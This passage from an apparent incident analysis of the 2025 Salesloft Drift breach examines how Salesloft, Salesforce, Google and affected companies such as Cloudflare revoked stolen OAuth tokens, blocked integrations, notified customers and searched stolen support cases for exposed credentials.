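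Parts of the queries may be missing too. In one of Salesloft's samples, the attackers search for cases in which the sender's email address matches a pattern, but the pattern is missing. Cloudflare's copy of the query on active users has the placeholder ":x" where Google's copy has "true". Similar placeholders appear in Salesforce's own examples from the Unique Query log, so that log probably leaves out some of the values. Without them, an investigator cannot rerun the search to see which records it would match.

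Salesforce describes the real-time API event as the only one of its API logs that specifies which records and fields someone queried. Salesforce's sample entry lists the identifiers of all 16 accounts that a query returned. With those identifiers and a backup from the same date, an investigator could look up what the records contained. Avalara has not said whether it had this log turned on.

A company that cannot determine exactly what the attackers' searches returned has to work from what they could have returned. Avalara concluded that the searches gave access to business contact details, case information, sales operations data and billing line items, but not to attached files. Cloudflare assumed that the attackers had all the text entered in its cases, searched that text for its own API tokens and found 104.

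## Revoking Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August

On 20 August 2025, two days after the last known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token that Drift held for Salesforce. Salesforce also removed Drift from AppExchange, its marketplace for outside applications. Salesloft then asked Drift administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce.

In its notice of 20 August, Clari/Salesloft said it had revoked "connections between Drift and Salesforce", but did not make clear whether an attacker who was already logged in would lose access. Only in a later notice did it say it had revoked access and refresh tokens. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, dates that notice to 26 August, while IT Brew's *Salesloft Drift data breach exposes Salesforce customer data* dates it to 25 August.

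The date of the delisting is less certain because the first notice did not mention the marketplace. Salesforce places the delisting between the detection and the notification of affected customers. Cloudflare received its notification on 23 August, so if that order is exact, Drift had left the marketplace by then.

### Who noticed the theft

On 20 August, Salesloft wrote on its site that it had detected a security issue in Drift that day. IT Brew misattributes this statement to Salesforce. Salesforce wrote in its *Security Advisory* (2025), posted on its status site on 26 August, that its security teams had detected unusual activity involving the Drift app.

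Both statements may be true. The attackers sent their requests from rented servers and Tor straight to Salesforce, without needing to go through Drift's systems. Salesforce was much better placed than Salesloft to see one application reading large amounts of data in many tenants. Perhaps Salesforce noticed the requests and told Salesloft, which then found the problem in Drift. Neither company has confirmed this sequence.

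Salesforce has not said what its teams noticed. It could have been the Tor addresses, the attackers' unusual user agent, the volume of data or a customer's question. Mitiga's investigators saw the Tor traffic before the campaign became public, so Salesforce may not have been the first to notice.

Salesforce hasn't said when it first noticed the activity, which matters for judging the response. If its teams first saw it on 20 August, Salesforce and Salesloft revoked the tokens the same day. If they saw it on 16 August, the attacker stole Cloudflare's support cases while the companies were deciding what to do. Allen Tsai, a Salesforce spokesman, told IT Brew that all the company's official statements were on its status site, but the notice there doesn't include the date or what alerted the company.

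Salesforce has made little information public about those days. Its *Security Advisories*, a dated list, has entries about other products for 22 and 25 August but none about Drift until 27 August. The companies revoked the tokens twelve days after the first known theft, but the public record does not show how long it took to notice the theft and how long it then took to act.

### Whether revocation ends a live session

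A stolen access token works until it expires, so cancelling the refresh token would be too slow if it only stopped the thief from getting a new access token.

Salesforce's *Revoking OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens and Refresh Tokens* (2011) compares revoking an access token to logging out, in that the session ends but the application keeps its authorization. Revoking the refresh token ends the authorization and cancels every outstanding access token issued from that refresh token. Salesforce's developer reference pages, *OauthToken Class* and *Revoking OAuth Tokens*, describe the same behaviour.

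The 20 August revocation should therefore have cut off any attacker in the middle of a query. It should also have protected the results of finished bulk exports that the attackers had not yet downloaded, since they would have needed a valid token to download them.

Setting refresh tokens to expire immediately would not have had this effect, because Salesforce applies that rule only when an application next tries to use the refresh token.

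A program revokes a token by sending it to a web address in the customer's tenant. Salesloft stored the tokens for all of Drift's customers, so it could have sent these requests itself without waiting for customers to act. Salesforce could presumably also have revoked the tokens from its side. The companies say they worked together but have not described how they revoked the tokens.

A customer's administrator revokes Drift's tokens from a settings page, because the customer does not have a copy of them. An older edition of Salesforce's *Manage Current OAuth Connected App Sessions* describes a page that lists every application with a current token and the users who have approved it. The administrator can click "Revoke" to end one user's connection or "Revoke All" to end all of them.

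### The other ways to cut off an application

Revoking tokens was one of several methods available in August for stopping access. The methods differ in who can use them, how much access they stop and how easy they are to undo.

| Method | Who can do it | What stops at once | What continues | What breaks for customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke one access token | Anyone who holds the token | One session | The refresh token, which can obtain a new access token | Little, because the application can reconnect by itself |
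| Revoke one refresh token | The vendor, the user who approved the application, or the tenant's administrator | One grant, including its live sessions | Other grants in the same tenant, and all other tenants | The integration for that user, until someone approves it again |
| Revoke all of an application's tokens | An administrator in one tenant; the vendor or Salesforce in all of them | Every existing grant and live session | The application's ability to receive new tokens | The integration, until an administrator reconnects it |
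| Rotate the client secret | The application's owner, here Salesloft | Refreshing tokens with the old secret, if the platform requires the secret and cancels the old one immediately | Possibly access tokens already in use | Sometimes nothing; some products need every customer to reconnect |
| Block the connected app | An administrator in one tenant; Salesforce in all of them | Every live session and all new ones | The application's access to other platforms | The integration, until someone lifts the block |
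| Remove it from the marketplace | The vendor or Salesforce | Discovery by new customers | Existing connections, and reconnection by existing customers | Nothing for those already using it |
| Deactivate the integration's user account | The tenant's administrator | Drift's access through that account | Grants that other users approved | Everything else that depends on the account |

Administrators could easily confuse blocking a connected app with uninstalling it, which does much less. According to Salesforce, uninstalling removes only the rules that the customer had set for the app. Users can still access it, with fewer restrictions. An administrator who uninstalled Drift could have left the connection open and removed a limit on how long its tokens lasted.

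A change of client secret takes effect at different speeds on different platforms. For Salesforce's newer type of application record, the old credentials keep working for 30 days unless the owner cancels them immediately, according to the documentation for sfdx-hardis, an open-source tool for managing Salesforce. A responder who overlooked that option would leave a thief with working credentials for another month. On HubSpot, existing refresh tokens survive the change but work only with the new secret, according to a reply in *Rotate App Secret*, a thread on the company's user forum. Changing the secret there would stop a thief who had copied the old one, and customers would not have to reconnect.

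Veeam's *Changing Connected App Tokens*, part of the instructions for a backup product, warns that after an administrator changes the connected app's key and secret, all backups and restores will fail until someone reauthorises every Salesforce connection. Salesloft later said that rotating its client keys had invalidated the affected tokens, so Drift's customers probably had to reauthorise their connections too.

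Deactivating the user account is an even cruder way to cut off an application. A grant lets an application act on behalf of the user who approved it, so deactivating that user should end the application's access. An administrator could do this with little disruption if Drift had a separate account, as in the tenants that Mitiga described. But if a company had connected Drift through an employee's account, the employee would have lost access to Salesforce too. Drift might also have kept its access through another user's grant, because one application can hold several grants in the same tenant.

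Delisting an app does the least to stop a theft in progress. According to Salesforce's *Make Your AppExchange Listing Private*, when a vendor withdraws its own listing, customers can no longer find it by searching, but anyone with the link can still open it. Salesforce's removal of Drift may have been stricter, but it did not stop existing customers from connecting, and Salesforce had to disable the connection separately eight days after it revoked the tokens. In its rules for vendors, *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps*, Salesforce also treats delisting an app and suspending its connection as separate penalties.

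### Why every customer's tokens had to go

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, not just the ones that someone had visibly misused. The published evidence supports that choice.

Revoking only selected tokens would have required a reliable list of victims, which the companies probably did not have on 20 August. Cloudflare heard from them on 23 August, and Avalara discovered on 27 August that it was affected.

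Even a complete list of data thefts would have missed customers whose tokens the attackers had copied but not yet used, because copying a token leaves no trace in Salesforce's logs. The attackers had reached a store of tokens for many customers, and the responders had no published way of telling which tokens had been copied. If the companies had waited for each token to show signs of misuse, they would have protected each remaining customer only after it had lost data.

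Waiting was riskier because the attackers could log in and finish an export within minutes. A team that reviewed suspicious logins one at a time would have acted only after the attackers had taken the data.

The disruption to unaffected customers was small by comparison. Drift could not look up visitors in Salesforce or save chats there until an administrator reconnected it, which Salesloft described as a four-step process. Neither company has published how many customers had connected the two products.

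Any delay in revoking the tokens could have let the attackers steal another company's support records. The one serious argument for moving more quietly was that cancelling every token at once told the attackers they had been noticed. If they were still inside Drift's cloud environment, they could have removed traces there or hurried to use tokens for other platforms. Investigators sometimes watch an intruder for a while for this reason, but here that would have meant watching the attackers in the tenants of companies that had not agreed to take the risk. No source reports that the attackers reacted to the revocation.

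The companies revoked every customer's Drift tokens for Salesforce, but not the tokens that Drift held for mailboxes and other services. The same reasoning applied to those tokens, because the attackers could have copied them too. The attackers had already used Drift Email tokens on 9 August, but those tokens stayed valid after the 20 August revocation.

### What the revocation could still prevent

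Much of the damage was done by 20 August. The attackers had finished exporting Cloudflare's cases three days earlier, and revoking the tokens could not recover that data. Any passwords and keys in the stolen records also kept working until their owners replaced them.

The amount of further theft the revocation prevented depends on whether the attackers had already finished. Larsen and colleagues write that the thefts continued until "at least" 18 August, the date of the last activity they had seen, but the attackers may not have meant to stop then. No source reports a theft on 19 August or on the 20th before the revocation.

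The attackers may already have taken what they wanted. They did not return to Cloudflare after 17 August, although Drift's token for Cloudflare's Salesforce tenant would have worked for another three days. If they had also finished with every other customer by 20 August, the revocation only prevented later visits.

Those visits could still have been valuable to the attackers because new support cases arrive every day. After the announcement, some would have contained customers' questions about the theft and perhaps new credentials. Drift could also change records in Salesforce, so its tokens may have allowed the attackers to alter or delete a customer's data. They reportedly deleted their own export jobs, but there are no reports that they altered or deleted anything else.

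The revocation may instead have interrupted the attackers. At Cloudflare, they took about four and a half days to get from their first login to the bulk export. On the same schedule, a company they first entered on 17 August would have lost its cases on the 21st or 22nd, so the revocation would have prevented the theft. Cloudflare may not have been typical, though, since the attackers moved much faster elsewhere.

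Failed requests could help determine whether the revocation ended a theft in progress or came too late to matter. If the attackers had intended to continue, they would probably have tried Drift's tokens again after 20 August, and Salesforce would have rejected the requests. Salesforce could look for such attempts in all its customers' tenants, but it has not published a count, and until it does, neither conclusion is justified.

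If the companies had revoked the tokens at any time on 16 August, the attackers could not have used them to bulk-export Cloudflare's data the next morning. They might still have kept some records from the query they ran on 13 August.

### The instruction to reconnect

In a notice on 20 August, Salesloft told Drift administrators how to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. They were to open the Salesforce entry in Drift's settings, click "Disconnect" and then "Connect Account", and log in to Salesforce to authorise Drift. Salesloft said the change might take a minute or so to process.

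These steps repeated the original consent procedure, so they gave Drift new tokens. In its notice of 25 or 26 August, Salesloft again told administrators to log in to restore the integration. The Hacker News and the security company Arctic Wolf both repeated this instruction. Customers could follow it until 04:09 UTC on 28 August, when Salesforce disabled Drift's connection. For a little over a week, therefore, customers who followed Salesloft's instructions were giving new working tokens to a company whose intrusion Mandiant later dated to 5 September.

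No source reports that anyone stole or misused the new tokens, so the danger to them is an inference. The attackers would have had to use them before Salesforce disabled the connection, and it is not known whether they could still reach Drift's token store by then. The number of new tokens at risk is also unknown, because Salesloft has not said how many customers reconnected.

Salesloft could have seen the problem with the instruction at the time. Only Drift and Salesforce should have held these tokens, yet someone else was using them in many tenants at once. Tricking each customer's staff separately would have been slow, so the most likely source was Drift itself. Salesloft said in the same notice that it was still investigating. Until it knew how the tokens had got out, it had no good reason to believe that new ones kept in the same place would be safe.

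Salesloft may have had information that made reconnecting look safe. It said it had detected an issue in the Drift application but has never described what it found that day. Perhaps it had closed what it took to be the whole leak. Any such judgement came before Mandiant began the outside investigation that traced the intrusion through GitHub and AWS.

Waiting would have been inconvenient but bearable. Drift stayed online without Salesforce between 28 August and 5 September, so customers could presumably still chat with visitors, though Drift could not save the conversations in Salesforce. Salesloft could have asked customers to accept the same arrangement on 20 August.

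The instruction also conflicted with the delisting. Salesforce had removed Drift from its marketplace pending an investigation, which made the application harder for new customers to find, but existing customers, whose records the attackers had been copying, could still reauthorise it. Salesforce could have prevented this by blocking Drift on 20 August, and any customer's administrator could have blocked it in their own tenant.

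Some customers took the precaution of disconnecting Drift themselves. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025), the security company disconnected Drift from its Salesforce environment as soon as it learned of the event. The attackers had already taken data, mostly business contact details, internal sales records and basic case information. Disconnecting protected the company from a second theft whether or not the attackers were still inside Drift.

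A customer that did reconnect had reason to search its logs past the last known theft on 18 August and past the revocation, because stopping at either date would miss any misuse of the new tokens. Unit 42 recommended reviewing Salesforce activity from 8 August to the present, which covers the days when those tokens were in use.

Salesforce handled a similar case differently the following year. In June 2026 its teams detected unusual activity through an app from Klue, another software supplier. In its first announcement, Salesforce (2026) said that customers could not connect through the app until further notice. Klue's customers did not get a week after that to hand over new tokens. Salesforce has not said whether it changed its approach because of Drift.

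## Cutting off the remaining connections, 26 August to 5 September

In its first notice, on 20 August, Salesloft said the problem did not affect customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce. Five or six days later Clari/Salesloft said more firmly that it had "determined" these customers were unaffected. GTIG repeated the assurance in its 26 August advisory, attributing it to Salesloft. On 28 August Larsen and colleagues corrected it and told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

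GTIG changed its advice after finding that the attackers had used Drift Email tokens to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts on 9 August, the day after the first known Salesforce theft. Salesloft's assurance was therefore already wrong when the company gave it.

Salesloft has not explained how it reached its conclusion. The most likely explanation is that it judged the scope by where thefts had been found, which was in Salesforce. But the attackers had taken the tokens from Drift, which also held tokens for other platforms, so thefts from those platforms could have gone unnoticed.

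### How far the exposure reached

Drift could connect to 58 outside products, according to a Salesloft guide cited in CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations*. Krebs on Security, citing Google, reports that the attackers stole tokens for "hundreds" of services, including Slack, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Google's advisory contains neither the number nor that list, so the figure of 58 is better documented.

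The Google mailboxes are the only publicly identified case of misuse outside Salesforce. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant told CyberScoop that there was evidence of "other platforms that were impacted as well", but he did not name them, and neither did Salesloft in its two summaries of Mandiant's investigation. GTIG did not change its estimate of how many organisations might be affected.

Carmakal's team had also found a victim that might have been a former Drift customer, but had not yet confirmed this. A company that stops using Drift may not cancel the permissions it gave Drift in other products, in which case a stolen token or key may still work long after the contract ends.

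According to its *Advisory* (2025), the security company Sophos used Drift with no direct link to Salesforce, so Salesloft's first notice gave it no reason to act. After the later warnings, Sophos replaced all its Drift-related secrets, revoked Drift's access and asked its own suppliers whether they had been affected. It found that a third party's affected system held limited support data about 20 Sophos customers. Salesloft's assurance could not have covered this exposure, which depended on the connections of a customer's suppliers.

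### API keys and the request to customers

Salesloft first asked customers to act on connections other than Salesforce in a notice about API keys, probably published on 27 August. The notice is undated on Salesloft's site, but it announces the hiring of Mandiant and the cyber insurer Coalition, and Krebs on Security dates that hiring to 27 August. Sophos dates a wider Salesloft warning to the same day and says it confirmed that all Drift integrations could be affected.

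In the notice, Clari/Salesloft asked only customers who had connected Drift to other products by API key to revoke those keys, and said it was handling the OAuth connections itself. It did not explain why its advice had changed or withdraw its earlier assurance. Of the notices still on its site, the first that described all Drift integrations as potentially compromised came after 6 September, more than a week after GTIG's warning.

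Customers had to do most of the work themselves. An administrator opened Drift's settings to see which products were connected, then went to each product to revoke the old key. Salesloft also told customers to create a new key and enter it in Drift. They still had to revoke the old key because a product may accept several keys at once, and the stolen one would otherwise keep working.

Entering new keys in Drift carried the same risk as reconnecting Salesforce after 20 August, because the attackers might still have been able to copy the new keys. There is no evidence that they did, but a careful customer would have revoked the old keys and waited before creating new ones. When Salesloft repeated its advice in early September, shortly before taking Drift offline, it told customers to revoke their keys and no longer mentioned reconnecting. Customers who had followed the first instruction then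 had to revoke the replacement keys.

In a later notice, Salesloft asked the companies whose products connected to Drift to revoke the keys as well. This could help where a customer had missed the request or had stopped using Drift. But a provider may not know which of its customers' keys were stored in Drift. It could search its logs for keys used from Drift's published IP addresses, but it would miss any that Drift had not used in the period the logs covered.

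The API-key request is the hardest step in the response to assess, because nobody has published how many customers or providers revoked their keys and there was no central record of the keys. A platform, by contrast, can confirm that it has disabled an OAuth integration for everyone.

### Salesforce's two blocks

Salesforce disabled Drift's connection at 04:09 UTC on 28 August, which was 9:09 p.m. on 27 August at its San Francisco headquarters. Accounts therefore differ on the date. Salesforce gives 27 August in its list of advisories, and CyberScoop reports that the company announced the block late that day. Krebs on Security uses 28 August.

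Later on 28 August, Salesforce blocked every other Salesloft product. The times below come from Salesforce's status log, Clari/Salesloft's notices and Salesloft's status page, *Salesforce Integrations* (2025).

| UTC | US Eastern | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 04:09 | 12:09 a.m. | Salesforce disables Drift's connection |
| 04:39 | 12:39 a.m. | Salesforce announces the block |
| 19:16 | 3:16 p.m. | Salesforce announces that it has disabled all Salesloft apps |
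| 19:30 | 3:30 p.m. | Salesloft announces that Salesforce has disabled Drift's connections to Salesforce, Slack and Pardot |
| 19:59 | 3:59 p.m. | Salesloft says it is investigating disconnections and sync errors between Salesloft and Salesforce |
| 22:15 | 6:15 p.m. | Salesloft announces that Salesforce has disabled all its integrations |

Salesforce owns Slack and Pardot, so it could cut Drift off from all three platforms. Its announcement that night mentioned only the Salesforce connection. The exact time of the Slack and Pardot blocks is unknown, but they were in place by 3:30 p.m. Eastern.

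Salesloft's 3:30 p.m. notice was already out of date, since Salesforce had announced the wider block 14 minutes earlier. Half an hour later, Salesloft was still investigating the resulting errors as if it did not know their cause. Either Salesforce had not told Salesloft about the wider block, or the people writing Salesloft's notices had not heard. The Hacker News (2025) noted the gap of nearly three hours between Salesloft's two announcements. During that time, a customer relying on Salesloft for information could easily have mistaken the deliberate block for a technical fault.

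### The block on products with no sign of theft

The second block affected Salesloft's main product, which sales teams use to plan and send emails, make calls and track deals. Salesforce called the block a precaution and said it was still assessing the situation. Salesloft replied that it had no evidence of malicious activity in these integrations and no indication that they were at risk.

Customers could still use much of the product. They could send emails, make and record calls, book meetings and import contacts from a file. But they lost the features that depended on current Salesforce data, as Clari/Salesloft explained the next day:

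- Salesloft stopped recording sales activity in Salesforce.
- Users could not import records from Salesforce or create new ones there.
- Changes to leads, contacts, accounts and sales opportunities no longer passed between the two systems.
- Automatic rules that relied on Salesforce updates did not run.
- The deal-tracking and forecasting pages were unavailable or showed old data.

Most of Salesloft's AI agents kept working from previously copied data, so their output could become outdated as customer records changed in Salesforce.

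Other suppliers' customers noticed the block too. On 29 August Orum, another sales-software company, warned its users that they might see errors and offered to help them set up a different integration (*Salesforce and Salesloft*, 2025). Salesforce lifted the block after just under ten days, and customers then had to reconcile two sets of records that had changed separately. In the Salesloft forum thread *SalesLoft SalesForce Integration Restored* (2025), an administrator asked on 8 September how to find and close gaps in the data. No one has published an estimate of the total cost.

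The block is not known to have stopped any theft. Mandiant later found no sign that the attackers had compromised Salesloft's main product and confirmed that it was technically separate from Drift, which supports Salesloft's statement.

Salesforce could not have known that on 28 August. Mandiant was still looking for the cause, and the attackers had reached tokens at a company that ran both products. Salesloft had also just been wrong about which customers were at risk, so its new assurance deserved little trust until someone outside the company had checked it. If the attackers had the main product's tokens as well, waiting for the first sign of misuse could have let them steal more customers' records. The disruption was considerable, but customers could recover from it by reconciling their data, which would not have undone a theft.

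Salesforce had good reason for the second block, but it treated the two products inconsistently. It cut off Salesloft's main product without any sign of theft there, but it had let customers reconnect Drift for a week after attackers used its tokens to steal data.

The main fault in carrying out the second block was poor communication. A joint announcement before the disconnection would have spared customers the confusion. Salesforce would have had to give only short notice, because any attacker with working tokens could have used that time to copy more data.

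### Google and the mailbox tokens

Google announced on 28 August that it had identified the affected Workspace users, revoked the Drift Email tokens and disabled the integration between Workspace and Drift. It was also notifying the affected companies' administrators. Because Google disabled the integration when it revoked the tokens, customers could not give Drift new Workspace tokens, as they had been able to do with Salesforce tokens for a week.

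The announcement came 19 days after the known mailbox access on 9 August. For the first 11 of those days, Salesloft had not yet announced any problem with Drift. By 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce had decided that Drift's Salesforce tokens were unsafe. The responders could most easily have avoided the eight days of delay that followed, because the mailbox tokens came from the same application.

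On 20 August, Google apparently did not yet know about the mailbox access. It said its investigation confirmed on 28 August that the Drift Email tokens had been stolen, so it acted on the day of that finding or very soon after. Salesloft was better placed to act earlier because it knew which platforms Drift connected to, and it could have asked Google on 20 August to disable Drift Email as a precaution. Neither company has said whether Salesloft did so.

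Astrix, a security company, independently warned in its *Critical Update* that the Workspace tokens were still active, although the Salesforce tokens were not. The warning, evidently written before Google acted, also described the attackers' operations through Drift Email as active. Google has reported mailbox access only on 9 August, so it is unclear whether the attackers returned during the following 19 days.

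The permissions for each Drift Email connection covered only the mailbox that the customer had chosen, which limited the damage. Google said the attackers could not have used the connection to reach other accounts in the same company. However, the software company Elastic discovered that one mailbox could still contain valuable information.

Elastic began an investigation after the public disclosures of 26 August, although nobody had told it that it was affected. It found that its Salesforce system was untouched but that Drift Email had exposed a single mailbox. An attacker may have been able to read incoming messages there, but not to send or change any. Elastic searched the mailbox, found a small number of incoming emails containing credentials that might still work, and warned the customers concerned.

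Elastic reported that the mailbox was exposed but did not report that anyone had read it. Elastic may have received no notification because the attackers had never used the token. If so, notifications based on known misuse would have missed the mailbox, and the credentials in its emails would have remained at risk without Elastic's own search. People had sent credentials to the mailbox, which a company cannot prevent. An administrator might have considered such a mailbox harmless because Drift Email existed to sort replies to marketing campaigns.

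### Why no one could revoke everything

Each company controls which tokens its own products accept. Salesforce could reject Drift's requests to Salesforce, Slack and Pardot, and Google could reject its requests to Workspace, including Gmail. Neither company could block Drift from the other's products or see every product that a customer had connected to Drift.

Salesloft had the broadest view and held the OAuth tokens for every customer. It could change Drift's client secrets or ask each platform to cancel the tokens. It could not cancel an API key, because the key belonged to the customer's account with another company, and deleting its own copy of the key would not have stopped the attackers from using theirs.

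| Connection | Who cut it off | Known action | First known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Salesloft and Salesforce | Tokens revoked on 20 August; integration disabled on 28 August | 8 August |
| Slack and Pardot | Salesforce | Integrations disabled by 28 August | None published |
| Google Workspace | Google | Tokens revoked and integration disabled, announced on 28 August | 9 August |
| Other OAuth connections, including Outlook | Salesloft | Client keys rotated, announced on 4 September | None published for a named platform |
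| API-key connections | Customers and the providers of each product | Salesloft requested revocation from about 27 August | None published |

It is unclear whether Microsoft also cut off Drift. Drift Email could connect to Outlook as well as Gmail, and Krebs on Security lists Azure among the services whose tokens the attackers stole. But neither Salesloft's notices nor the main reports on the incident describe any action by Microsoft comparable to Google's. Microsoft may have acted privately or found no misuse. Without a public statement, Outlook customers could not assume that Microsoft had blocked Drift, so they had reason to revoke Drift's access themselves.

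The same was true of most other products that Drift connected to. Sophos, for instance, had to ask its suppliers one by one. By 3 September, Salesforce and 6sense, a sales and marketing platform, had told Sophos they were unaffected, but it was still waiting for an answer about Eloqua, a marketing product.

A customer could cut off all its own connections without waiting for any of these companies. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, began doing so on 23 August, the day it learned of the problem and five days before Google and Salesforce announced their blocks. It disconnected Drift, invalidated its tokens and began removing related integrations, then started checking which of its suppliers used Drift. Some of Workday's Salesforce data had already been stolen, but these steps reduced the risk of another theft.

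Workday's approach depended on knowing what it had connected to Drift. Larsen and colleagues directed customers to the list in Drift's settings and advised them to search each connected product for signs of the attackers. A former customer might no longer have been able to open those settings, and in that case would have had to check its other products for permissions and keys it had once given to Drift.

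### New client keys and the Drift shutdown

By the evening of 4 September, Salesloft had rotated all the client keys (client secrets) it managed centrally. This was the only announced measure that could protect OAuth connections on platforms that had not blocked Drift themselves.

Clari/Salesloft said the change had "invalidated all affected tokens", but did not say when it made the change or how quickly it took effect on each platform. It had told customers around 27 August that it was handling the OAuth connections, so it could have acted at any time in the following eight days. If it waited until 4 September, the attackers had 15 days after the first revocation in which they might have used tokens for platforms other than Salesforce and Google.

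Salesloft also said that the change prevented the attackers from re-entering "the Drift environment via OAuth tokens". This wording is puzzling, because the stolen customer tokens gave access to systems such as Salesforce and Gmail, whereas the attackers had entered Drift's own environment through AWS. Salesloft may have meant that the attackers could no longer use Drift's connections to reach customers. If it meant that the new client keys had secured Drift's AWS environment, it has not explained how.

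Salesloft announced on 2 September that it would take Drift offline "in the very near future" (Martin, *Salesloft Takes Drift Offline to ‘Build Security’ Following Hack Targeting Salesforce Customers*). It gave the exact time in a status update posted at 7:51 p.m. Eastern on 4 September, according to Pingoru's copy of the entry, *Salesloft incident* (2025). Drift went offline at 6 a.m. on 5 September, about ten hours after that update and 64 hours after the first announcement.

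The chat window then disappeared from customers' websites, and Drift Email and the product's other features stopped working. Salesloft said taking Drift offline was the fastest way to review the application and make it more secure. While it was offline, customers could no longer add new tokens or keys to a system the attackers had already reached.

Taking Drift offline did not cancel credentials that the attackers had already copied. They could still use a stolen API key from their own computer, so Salesloft used the shutdown notice to repeat its request to revoke keys. Closing an application to customers also does not necessarily remove an intruder from its servers. To do that, Salesloft had to isolate Drift's infrastructure and replace the affected credentials, and it reported on 6 September that it had done both.

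Salesloft would have had good reason to take Drift offline on 28 August, when GTIG warned that every token connected to it might be compromised. By then Drift had lost its connections to Salesforce, Slack, Pardot and Google Workspace. Keeping it online for another eight days preserved website chat and the remaining integrations, but it also let customers enter new credentials in a system that Mandiant had not yet declared safe. Mandiant may have wanted the application running while it collected evidence, though Salesloft has not said so. The 64 hours' notice of the shutdown helped customers prepare to lose their chat service, but it would also have given any attacker still inside Drift time to copy more credentials.

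## Notifying customers and replacing the secrets in the stolen records

Revoking Drift's access did not disable the credentials in the records that the attackers had already copied. Customers who ask for technical help sometimes paste log files, settings or keys into the support case, and staff add internal notes to it. A password in that text keeps working until its owner changes it.

Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attackers mainly wanted credentials. After exporting a company's data, the attackers searched it for AWS access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud service where companies store and analyse data. Tyler McLellan of GTIG told CyberScoop that they moved the data to servers before searching it, so the victims' Salesforce logs could not show which secrets they had found.

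Cory Michal, head of security at the software company AppOmni, wrote in IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* that revoking Drift's tokens closed the original route, but stolen API keys and other credentials "remain valid until each customer rotates them", meaning replaces them. Salesforce and Salesloft could not do this for their customers because they had not issued most of these credentials and did not know which cases contained them. Each victim had to search its own records, and often only the victim's customers could replace the credentials it found.

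### Cloudflare from 20 August to 2 September

Attackers had already stolen the text of Cloudflare's support cases when Salesloft published its notice on 20 August, but Cloudflare had no indication that it was affected. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare directly that it was affected on Saturday 23 August. Cloudflare took the containment steps they recommended, then began a much wider response on Monday 25 August after receiving more information.

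Cloudflare disabled Drift's user account in Salesforce, revoked the associated client ID and secrets, and removed all Salesloft software and browser extensions from its systems. It also disconnected every other outside application from Salesforce. It had no evidence that these had been compromised, but it wanted to stop the attackers from using the stolen data to reach them. Between 26 and 29 August it began reconnecting them with new credentials and stricter controls, and set up a process to replace those credentials every week.

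The delays below run from the bulk export on 17 August.

| Date | What happened | Days after the export |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft revokes Drift's Salesforce tokens and publishes a notice | 3 |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare | 6 |
| 25 August | Cloudflare widens its response and examines the stolen text for credentials | 8 |
| 26 to 29 August | Cloudflare replaces the API tokens it finds | 9 to 12 |
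| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers by email and in its dashboard | 16 |

If some case data left on 13 August, as Cloudflare writes in its narrative, the last delay was 20 days.

The Drift tokens were revoked three days after the theft, and Cloudflare was notified three days after that. Cloudflare then took ten days to notify its customers. It used that time to work out what the attackers had taken and to replace its own tokens, which protected customers who had pasted one into a support case. But it could not protect those who had pasted in an AWS key or a database password, and they did not hear about the theft until 2 September.

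Cloudflare could have sent a short general warning on 25 August and the details later. Workday took that approach. While it was still searching its support cases, it urged all its customers to replace any credentials they had shared in them. An early warning makes many people look for credentials they never shared, and the company may have to correct it. But Cloudflare's customers could download their own case histories from its dashboard, so checking would have taken them little effort, and eight extra days to replace credentials could have helped because the attackers were already testing credentials.

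### Searching by pattern and by randomness

Cloudflare wrote its own tools to search the stolen text, combining pattern matching with a measure of randomness called entropy.

Pattern matching works because many services issue credentials in a fixed format. For example, a long-term AWS access key ID is AKIA followed by 16 more characters. The ID is not secret, but people often paste it next to the secret key.

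Entropy helps to find credentials that have no fixed shape. If each distinct character *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of a string, the string's entropy is

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

bits per character. A random 40-character key can score as high as 5.3 bits, while the word "password" scores 2.75. The measure works poorly on short strings, because a string of *n* characters cannot score more than log₂ *n*. Even a perfectly random eight-character password scores at most 3 bits, barely more than the word "password". A tool that flags only strings above 4 bits will therefore miss every password of 16 characters or fewer.

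Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen records, replaced each one as soon as it found it, and saw no suspicious activity involving them. It had designed its search tools to find its own secrets, so the count excludes other companies' keys and any passwords that customers had typed into their support cases. Cloudflare has not estimated how many of those there were. It told customers to treat anything they had shared through its support system as compromised.

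### How other victims' exposure differed

The same kind of theft did far less harm at Proofpoint, an email security company. Proofpoint confirmed in *Salesloft Drift Supply Chain Incident Response* that someone had entered its Salesforce tenant through Drift. The attackers read its cases, but the company told CRN for *Proofpoint, Tenable, CyberArk Impacted In Third-Party Salesforce Breach* that these held only a small number of customer employees' names and business email addresses. Proofpoint said it stored no email messages, attachments or sensitive configuration data there. A company's losses depended heavily on what its support staff and customers had written in Salesforce over the years.

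Most of the data stolen from Palo Alto Networks was routine, but the company contacted a limited number of customers whose data might be more sensitive.

Several companies found that their first statements had been too reassuring. PagerDuty, whose software alerts engineers to technical failures, announced on 29 August that the incident had exposed no PagerDuty credentials. Six days later, Parekh (2025) reported in *Salesloft’s Drift Integration Security Incident Impacting Some PagerDuty Salesforce Data* that some customers had included PagerDuty API keys in their support cases. PagerDuty revoked those keys and contacted the customers. The earlier statement may have referred only to the company's own passwords, but customers could easily have read it as a reason to do nothing.

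Brightcove, a video-hosting company, made a similar correction on the same day. Its *Security Update Salesforce Salesloft Drift Incident* (2025) added client secrets, API tokens and passwords to the list of information the attackers might have taken.

The security company Zscaler published its account on 30 August and extended the list of exposed case fields on 3 and 7 September. The final list includes the description, the resolution notes and a field named "Data Collected", any of which could contain pasted text, although *Salesloft Drift Supply Chain Incident* (Curry, 2025) calls the fields "case header content", which sounds like subject lines and dates. Zscaler reported no misuse. It did not mention searching for customers' credentials, though it had replaced other API tokens as a precaution and tightened identity checks for customers who phone its support staff.

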